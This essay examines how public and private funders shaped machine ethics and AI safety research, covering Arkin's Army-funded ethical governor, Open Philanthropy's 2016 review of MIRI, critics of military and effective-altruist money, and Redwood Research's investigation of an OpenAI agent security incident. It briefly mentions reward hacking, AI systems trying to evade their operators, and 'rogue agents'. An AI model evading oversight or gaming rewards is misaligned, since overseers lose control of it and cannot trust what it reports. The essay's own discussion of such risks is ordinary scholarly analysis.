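The Andersons had civilian funding and built programs for medicine and eldercare, while Arkin had Army funding and built one for combat. Both used explicit rules that a person could read and check. These cases might suggest that the funder determined the setting but not the method.

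The comparison is too weak to show that funders shaped what was studied, because the researchers had their own reasons for choosing these settings. The Andersons wanted a subject on which ethicists agreed, and Arkin already specialised in military robots. However, his earlier DARPA funding may have helped lead him to that speciality, so it may partly explain why his interests matched his funder's in 2006.

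The shared method doesn't reveal much about the funders' influence either. Most of those who presented working programs at the 2005 symposium used logic, so two machine ethicists chosen at random would probably both have used explicit rules, whoever funded them. Both agencies may also have liked systems whose reasoning people could inspect. If so, they influenced both projects in the same direction, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

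A better test is to compare one researcher's work under different funders. When Arkin worked with NSF money, his robot was for patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, which suggests that the setting depended on the funder. But military money did not always require a military example. While Matthias Scheutz had Navy money, he and Bertram Malle wrote about a robot looking after a patient in pain at home. Bello, who oversaw the grant, liked to talk about medicine and rescue work, which may have helped.

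The setting could also have affected the design indirectly. Arkin's governor is essentially a veto, which makes sense for a weapon because holding fire is usually the safer mistake, at least for bystanders. A veto would be much less useful in eldercare, where a robot that does nothing may leave a patient without heart medicine, so the Andersons needed a rule that compared the harm of acting with the harm of not acting. Arkin could also take most of his rules from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, whereas no comparable code covered when a robot should keep reminding a patient. An agency that chooses the setting may influence which moral problem researchers try to solve, even if it has no opinion about how they should solve it.

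Two projects are too few to show how strong this influence was. Rejected proposals, such as any for military robots that NSF turned down, would help, but they are confidential.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Private donors rarely explain how they judge research, but Open Philanthropy did so in its 2016 review of agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on ideal reasoning. The review shows what happened when a large funder had a low opinion of a programme.

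Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work, and MIRI sent five papers and results from the previous 18 months. The selection leaned towards work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to see what another new researcher might add and to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of the judges, might have contributed to.

Four of the five papers dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, a program might assign a 10% chance that a very distant digit of pi is a 7, until it has time to calculate the digit. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs similar or identical to itself.

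Four technical advisers took part: Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them reviewed each of the four MIRI papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a whole day to discuss their views.

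Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, with less confidence, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might support. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Most reviewers found the mathematics nontrivial but unimpressive, although one thought relatively few computer scientists could have written the paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

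The four advisers may have been biased. All of them had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a different agenda based on machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had expressed interest in funding that agenda. They were not necessarily wrong. The outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed too, and few people were qualified to judge the work. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the adviser most optimistic about MIRI.

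MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not its research had made progress. If this was right, the reviews were poor evidence about progress, and donors had no obvious way to tell good work on agent foundations from bad.

After the review, Open Philanthropy decided to give MIRI $500,000 for a year instead of $1.5 million. It made the grant partly because its staff thought their assessment might be wrong. They also valued having researchers who thought differently from the rest of the field, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on giving AI the right values, a problem it had written about in depth as early as 2001. They also wanted to compensate MIRI for the large amount of time its staff had spent on the review.

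Funders' judgements may matter more in alignment than in most sciences because other checks are scarce. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers are a small sample, and new papers seldom have replications to cite. Still, few researchers seem to get as much outside scrutiny as MIRI got from a single prospective donor.

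### The larger grant of 2017

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and accepted much of the criticism as reasonable. Reviewers had thought two of the papers unimportant and unlikely to lead anywhere, but MIRI replied that they had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result that it was still writing up. Logical induction was the fifth item in the review. MIRI had presented it to Dewey and Christiano in person, but outside reviewers had not seen it because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential at the time.

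Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them as a program has more time to run. The program treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays out if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The program therefore has to correct any pattern of errors that such a strategy could exploit.

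In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant:

$3.75 million ÷ 3 years = $1.25 million a year

This was two and a half times the previous year's grant and close to the yearly amount Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, an outstanding machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively, and it had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Second, it had made several more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

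Neither reason shows that Open Philanthropy changed its mind about agent foundations. Its staff were still sceptical after weighing all their advisers' opinions, but they had become more confident of a weaker claim, that the research had a real chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. That was enough for a funder willing to back long shots. The $500,000 was also never based purely on a judgement of the mathematics, since in 2016 Open Philanthropy had worried about how a larger sum would look.

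One review therefore helped to bring MIRI $3.75 million. To some extent, that was a lot of weight to put on one person's opinion. But an independent expert's enthusiasm for a project may be more informative than several other experts' lack of interest, particularly if most experts find most unusual ideas dull.

### Did MIRI change its agenda?

MIRI did start working on machine learning, announcing a new agenda on safe systems based on it in May 2016, before Open Philanthropy had announced its decision. The two organisations had talked for years, so MIRI could have been anticipating what a large donor would like. But Open Philanthropy was not pushing it towards machine learning. Its staff hoped that the new research might be better, but doubted that MIRI had much advantage in work closer to ordinary machine learning.

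MIRI also kept its agent foundations programme, which the reviewers had criticised. It planned to spend the $500,000 on both agendas, and the result that helped it win the 2017 grant came from agent foundations. The available evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy moved towards MIRI's position more than MIRI changed its research to suit Open Philanthropy.

Other donors made this possible. In 2016 MIRI expected to spend $1.8 million to $2 million and to raise $1.6 million to $2 million, not counting money from Open Philanthropy. Blake Borgeson had just given $300,000. The smaller grant affected how fast MIRI could grow but did not threaten its survival. An academic who depended on a single agency might have had to drop the subject after reviews like these, or at least stop hiring students to work on it.

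After 2017 Open Philanthropy had more power over MIRI, at least in principle, because it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had also warned in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. But the money was general support, so MIRI could still decide what to work on. Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, and set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee on effective altruism. Its view of the advantages and drawbacks of funding MIRI had changed little.

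MIRI eventually prioritized policy and public communication. In *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a timeline of the field's research directions, agent foundations dwindles to a single entry in 2024, which records MIRI's change of course, though researchers still publish on the subject. MIRI made this change roughly eight years after the critical reviews, so the reviews probably didn't cause it.

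In 2016 and 2017 Open Philanthropy also funded work outside MIRI, with large grants to Stuart Russell's Berkeley center and to OpenAI. Agent foundations could therefore become a smaller part of AI risk research without anyone at MIRI giving it up. But deep learning was improving quickly, and many researchers would have wanted to work on it without Open Philanthropy's encouragement. Its grants probably sped up a change that was already under way.

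### Money and a growing community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues looked at a less direct influence, on who enters the field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have formed a single community, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, find a job through a careers site run by effective altruists, and then read and write research on the community's forums.

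The researchers studied four parts of this community: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. According to the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, they began with the projects the FTX Future Fund was supporting in 2022. They also looked at 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist careers organisation, and interviewed people in the field. Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked, describes a companion project on what people do when they work on alignment.

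A study of how a community works, like this one, can reveal influences that no grant agreement would mention. A funder that pays for career advice affects who becomes a researcher, so it does not have to tell researchers what to study. Open Philanthropy's own explanations offer some support for this argument. Among its reasons for funding MIRI in 2016, it listed how well MIRI's values matched its own, especially on effective altruism. A technically similar group with different values might have found it harder to get funding.

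But not everyone the community funded was a believer. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to get out of teaching for a term and regarded it as just another grant. The money may have changed how these professors spent their time without changing their opinions. Ahmed also told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest and that not all of them were effective altruists.

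Examples like these show how the money could have shaped research, but not how much it did. The study had no comparison group of similar students or professors who never met the community, so it can't establish what the community's members would otherwise have studied. It appeared in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), whose editors had looked for papers about power that were struggling to find a publisher. Contributors reviewed one another's work, and reviewers who shared the authors' concerns may have been less likely to press them on alternative explanations.

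Companies may have had at least as much influence as philanthropists. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says effective altruism heavily influenced the direction of AI safety, and credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with defining the field's technical agenda. The five problems in that paper included reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people wanted, and the difficulty of supervising tasks that people cannot easily check. Four of the paper's six authors worked at Google or OpenAI, and in 2016 OpenAI had not yet received money from Open Philanthropy. Several authors had close ties to effective-altruist funders, but those funders did not pay for most of their research.

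Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) present the broadest challenge in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from influential work, and kept 383 after screening. Most dealt with practical problems in current systems, such as noisy data, deliberate attacks on a model and robots that explore unsafely while learning. They concluded that AI safety is much broader than research on existential risk and grew partly out of ordinary safety engineering.

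If Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are right, philanthropists cannot have shaped AI safety in this wide sense very much, since engineers would have studied noisy data anyway. But their result depends partly on their search terms. A search for "robust" will find many papers by people who have never thought of themselves as working on AI safety. They acknowledge that their review also leaves out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the community that Ahmed's team studied exchanges ideas. They sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk, and the rarest was undesirable behaviour. The most-cited examples in that category concern whether an agent will accept correction and what happens if it can rewrite its own code, two subjects that MIRI had worked on for years.

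The two studies are therefore compatible. Private donors probably had a strong influence on research about very capable AI and little on the much larger body of work on reliable machine learning. Their influence on the research in between is harder to judge. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers had multiplied since 2016, and they attributed the growth partly to the spread of deep learning. Open Philanthropy made AI a focus area that same year, so the timing fits donor funding as an explanation equally well.

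## Did the money make each field more or less credible?

Government grants probably helped machine ethicists gain standing in their universities, though the field stayed small. Military grants brought it attention, but also accusations that ethicists were making autonomous weapons seem acceptable. Private gifts kept AI risk research going when few academics took it seriously, but did little to persuade the rest that the work was good. AI risk research became much more respectable around 2015, and critics have since examined its funders more closely.

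### Public grants

An NSF grant is usually evidence that outside experts thought a proposal worth funding. This helps researchers in machine ethics, because hiring and promotion committees may know little about such an unusual subject. By the early 2020s NSF was giving early-career awards for robot ethics, so a young professor could build a career partly on the subject.

An NSF grant could be a weaker credential than it looked. The Andersons' first award was made without outside review, so it showed only that a program officer thought the idea was worth trying. Readers who saw NSF in a paper's acknowledgements would not have known this.

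The grants did not give the field much influence either. In the interview *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (Asaro, 2010), the philosopher Peter Asaro was disappointed that his profession had not organised a better response to AI and robots. Only a handful of groups were combining philosophy with engineering. He had the impression that medical ethics, and even the ethics of nanotechnology, had more money, more institutes and more effect on policy. That impression fits the size of the grants, since the Andersons had received only one small NSF award by then.

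NSF created exploratory grants in response to the usual complaint about public money, that review panels reject unorthodox ideas. A newer worry is that NSF will revive its shelved plan to let political appointees approve grants, which would make an award weaker evidence that scientists liked the project.

### Did ethicists lend cover to autonomous weapons?

Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepted that Ronald Arkin meant well. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey (2012) also acknowledged that Arkin's project had made the Army think about ethics. But he feared that military public relations staff would use the "artificial conscience" to calm political opposition, by promising that robots would eventually learn to spare civilians while civilians kept dying. He also thought commanders might use it to blame the machines for those deaths.

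Sharkey would rather have spent the money on training soldiers in ethics and monitoring their behaviour. Arkin's $290,000 would have paid for little of either in an army as large as America's, so Sharkey's point is stronger as an argument about priorities than as a complaint about the grant.

Sharkey thought part of the trouble was that words like "ethical" and "humane" misled people about military robots. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) compares these words to what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a program will do. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands, so McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone else was convinced.

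His example is a care home whose owner turns down the heating to save money, leaving the residents cold. The law then forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because people made the moral decision when they required it. Arkin's software is more complicated than a thermostat, but Sharkey's point about wording holds, because a lethal robot sounds safer when it is described as having a conscience than when the same robot is described as having a list of forbidden targets.

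Sharkey also described a case in which the research seems to have misled people. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, arguing against a ban on autonomous weapons, wrote that leading roboticists were working on algorithms to tell fighters from civilians and to judge whether harm to civilians is proportionate, but they cited only Arkin. Arkin's governor applies rules to information that other systems must supply, and nobody had built those systems. Sharkey concluded that Arkin had discussed both problems but was not doing research on either.

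This is the best evidence that the work made autonomous weapons easier to defend, since people used a small Army-funded prototype to argue against prohibition. But Anderson and Waxman were academics arguing their own views, and some of the military's advisers were less impressed with the work. According to Sharkey, a US defence advisory board cited Arkin's work and warned that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement".

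Asaro, who had worked as a consultant on the Navy's 2008 report, had a broader worry. He said philosophers in this area have to consider whether their own work could help justify "some terrible new weapon".

Asaro's most telling example was the American drone campaign in Pakistan. Supporters of armed robots talked of designing them to meet the standards of just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how it is right to fight. But Asaro argued that the most frequent use of lethal robots at the time fell outside those standards, because the CIA was using them in a country with which the United States was not at war. These drones had human operators, but the point applies equally to autonomous robots, which could follow every rule about how to fight and still take part in an attack that nobody should have ordered.

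Asaro was surprisingly favourable towards the governor itself as a safety device that would warn a human operator and require an override before the weapon fired. He disagreed with Arkin that such a system could outperform people in general, because wars keep producing situations that designers did not foresee. He wanted engineers to study what information people use when deciding whether to kill, then build systems that filter it and show how reliable it is.

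Asaro still wanted an international ban on autonomous lethal weapons, partly because commanders could use a safety device as an excuse. Suppose a commander sends robots to destroy a target that turns out to be a school. If the commander takes the same responsibility as for a missile strike, using robots changes little. But the commander might escape blame because the robots had a mechanism for preventing such mistakes.

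### How Arkin and Lin replied

Arkin knew these objections well. His 2014 slides include "Co-opting of effort by military for justification" among the reasons against autonomous weapons. The slides begin with a long list of the agencies and companies that had paid him, so he was not hiding the connection.

Arkin's main reply was that soldiers already kill too many civilians. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists reasons why people do this, including revenge, looting and strategic advantage, and argues that such thinking is alien to AI. Sharkey answered that a robot without anger also lacks sympathy and mercy. A commander can also decide to kill civilians for strategic advantage, and a robot could carry out the order without having any motive of its own. Arkin intended his robots to refuse unethical orders, but that would help only if the commander could not rewrite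 their rules.

Arkin also denied that researchers could avoid contributing to military systems by refusing military money. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) told colleagues that somebody would eventually use any valuable research in a military system, and that those who could not accept this might have to leave AI. This is plausible for a navigation algorithm, which has many uses, but less convincing for software that decides when a robot may kill, since hardly anyone outside the armed forces would need it.

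Arkin made modest claims for the project. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he called the research "baby-steps" and thought the debate it provoked mattered as much as the results. In the same essay, which acknowledges the Army's grant, he supported a United Nations expert's call for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots, so the grant does not appear to have bought his opinion. Military planners would have been happier with his view that autonomous weapons were probably inevitable and a ban unenforceable, a point he illustrated with a medieval pope's ban on the crossbow.

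By 2015 the two sides agreed on more than the argument about funding suggests. Arkin wanted people to be able to override autonomous weapons, and he welcomed systems that would advise human soldiers, much like those Asaro had proposed. They still disagreed about banning autonomous weapons. Arkin would accept a ban only if the technology proved unable to reduce civilian deaths.

The Army's money also helped make Arkin someone critics had to answer. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a review of the ethics of autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow organised most of the discussion around two rounds of debate between Arkin and his opponents. He found the theoretical case against the weapons weaker than critics had claimed, but still strong enough to justify prohibiting them.

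When his group released the Navy's 2008 report to the public, Patrick Lin, who led the study, commended the Office of Naval Research for its foresight in supporting the work, according to the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group. The Navy paid for a report on the dangers of its own plans and the authors could publish it, and both facts count in the Navy's favour.

Lin also recognized that an ethicist might have little power. When the Pentagon was looking for one, he asked in The Christian Science Monitor (2019) what would happen if that person objected to a facial recognition system that the department badly wanted. The ethicist might be an employee worried about keeping the job, or someone on a two-year contract who could go back to a university. Research grants seem to leave professors fairly free to object, because a professor who offends the Navy may lose a grant but keeps a salary.

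Military money does not seem to have harmed Lin's career. According to the profile *Patrick Lin* from CETEP, a research centre in Prague, he leads two NSF projects, one on AI and robot ethics, and is a senior investigator on a Defense Department project about the risks of military AI.

Military funding still carries some stigma. Asaro told The New Republic, in a discussion of DARPA's ASIMOV programme, that plenty of philosophers are unemployed, but he wondered how many want to work for the military. The people the magazine interviewed were nevertheless glad that the armed forces were at least considering ethics. One of them, the philosopher Jeremy Davis, had applied for ASIMOV funding himself. He feared that soldiers would justify a killing by saying the computer had told them to, which is close to what Sharkey had predicted.

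### Private gifts and academic respect

Nobody accused the Singularity Institute's donors of wanting to sell weapons, but their gifts did not help convince sceptical professors. A donation from Peter Thiel showed that he liked something about the institute, but it was no evidence that anyone competent had checked the research.

By 2016, when the institute had become MIRI, Open Philanthropy thought the problem went beyond a lack of credentials. Its staff believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, and that some had avoided the subject for fear of being associated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy did not say how many, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem in a document explaining why it was giving MIRI money.

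The same document contains a good defence of private funding. MIRI's work did not always fit an academic field, and traditional funders were less likely to support it than most other research Open Philanthropy was considering. If every donor had waited for academic approval, MIRI might not have survived long enough to help make alignment a recognised problem. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with inspiring or assisting other researchers who went on to do useful work.

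A donor can also arrange some outside scrutiny. Open Philanthropy published its outside reviewers' reports on MIRI's three finished papers, without naming the reviewers. Many journals don't publish their reviewers' reports. But this review came 16 years after MIRI was founded, and only because one prospective donor was willing to organize it.

Elon Musk's January 2015 gift changed the situation of academics who were interested in AI risk but did not want to join MIRI. By 2016, most of the AI researchers who agreed to talk to Holden Karnofsky and his colleagues seemed broadly supportive of work on the subject.

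The field had some respectability before Musk's gift. Leading researchers had already signed the open letter on beneficial AI, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, and deep learning was improving quickly. The gift probably mattered most because it gave sympathetic academics grants to apply for. The number of applications is weak evidence of what applicants believed, since a computer scientist may want a grant without sharing the donor's fears.

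The gift also did not end the stigma, which Open Philanthropy was still describing in 2016. A clearer sign of acceptance came in 2023, when NSF announced a competition for AI safety research, though Open Philanthropy helped pay for it.

### Charges against effective-altruist money

As AI risk research became respectable, its largest funder became more controversial. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The great majority of that money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

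Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that the couple's foundation supplied over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Many organisations received about 80% of their budgets from it. Such groups will hesitate to criticise Coefficient, and if Coefficient drops a subject, there may be no one else to fund it. Todd noted that the foundation had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether digital minds could have feelings.

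Coefficient accepts part of this criticism. Its staff have called for more independent funders, and estimate that the AI safety projects they recommend to other donors are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal projects that the couple's own foundation funds. By that estimate, the largest funder is leaving some of the better projects to others. Coefficient has an interest in attracting more donors, but it is also asking for funders who would make their own judgements and might disagree with it.

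Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a more fundamental attack in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. They trace the movements' ideas to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the same ideas motivate attempts to build artificial general intelligence, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability for harm to people now.

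Gebru and Torres's history has some basis, since early AI risk research was closely tied to transhumanism. But the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true, and many computer scientists worry about AI without belonging to any of the seven movements. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers test a system against a description of what it should do, and nobody can write such a description for a machine meant to do everything. Many AI risk researchers would agree that no one knows how to test such a machine adequately, but they disagree with Gebru and Torres about whether to study the problem or build only systems with defined tasks.

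Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, conceded to the news site Semafor that effective altruism "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he defended its underlying goal. The collapse of FTX is part of that baggage. Berger is not an obvious ideologue about AI, since he joined the organisation to work on global health and was at first sceptical of its interest in the subject.

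Coefficient's spending is also broader than its critics sometimes imply. TNW reports that it expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, including $1 billion for health charities that GiveWell recommends:

$2 billion − $1 billion = $1 billion for everything else

The health money is a one-off increase, but the remainder still has to cover animal welfare, scientific research and other causes as well as AI. The forecast of $1 billion for AI safety alone in the funders' survey therefore looks too high.

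Politicians and commentators have also complained that the money buys influence over policy. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations that these donors support. In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longstanding critic of the AI risk movement, published a map of its funding that totalled nearly $3 billion. The total includes both past and projected grants, so it does not measure what the movement has spent. The map also cannot show how much influence the money bought.

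The complaint is still partly fair, because donors concerned about AI risk pay for advocacy and public communication as well as laboratory work, and some now pay for journalism. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, will give $10 million by the end of 2027 to support coverage of AI. Even if the grants leave reporters free to write what they like, readers who distrust the movement will have a reason to distrust the coverage.

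Under American law, the foundation of Coefficient's main donors cannot pay for election campaigns and can give very little support to lobbying, but the couple could spend their personal money on both. Semafor also asked Berger about the charge that this style of giving ignores the democratic institutions that made such fortunes possible. He replied that Coefficient does fund work in the United States, but that other donors already serve the country comparatively well. This is a good reason to send money abroad, but it does not explain why a few donors should have so much say in how a government treats AI.

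### Independence from AI companies

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which removed the simplest conflict of interest but perhaps not every one. If the shares eventually pay for grants, the causes the couple care about will still get more money when Anthropic's value rises.

The question became more pressing in 2026 because of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, meaning ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to evade their operators. Coefficient had awarded Redwood $36,566,000 in November 2025, nearly five times what the Navy spent on its entire moral competence project. In July 2026 OpenAI had a serious security incident involving its AI agents and brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit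 that evaluates advanced AI systems.

Donors with a stake in Anthropic were therefore the main funders of a grant to an organisation that investigated Anthropic's chief competitor. TNW offers no evidence that this affected the findings, and Redwood supplied only one of the three investigators. Any bias might make an investigator harsher on OpenAI, or gentler on Anthropic if it had a similar incident. OpenAI's own role is at least as important, because it chose the investigators and gave them access. An organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, whoever pays its staff.

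Berger defended the arrangement. He rejected the idea that Coefficient serves one company, saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He told Semafor that building safeguards is "a really natural role for philanthropy", because government will not move as fast and "you don't necessarily want [the AI companies] regulating themselves". He pointed out that the public AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain have struggled to keep their staff, and said philanthropists could pay for such work until regulators were ready.

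This is a reasonable defence of paying for Redwood in 2026, when the realistic alternative may have been less outside scrutiny. It is weaker as a plan for the longer term, because the next large donors are likely to have even closer ties to the companies. Berger expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic, which has since listed its shares, and OpenAI both go public. The figure resembles an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who valued the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assumed that they would give away a tenth each year:

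0.1 × $370 billion = $37 billion

If even a small part of that paid for investigations, the companies' owners and staff would be financing the inspection of their own products, much as weapons makers are helping to set the ethical tests for weapons under DARPA's ASIMOV programme. Passing the money through a public body, as Britain's Alignment Project does for research grants, would make the investigators more independent of the companies. But that body would have to pay its staff well enough to keep the companies from hiring them away.
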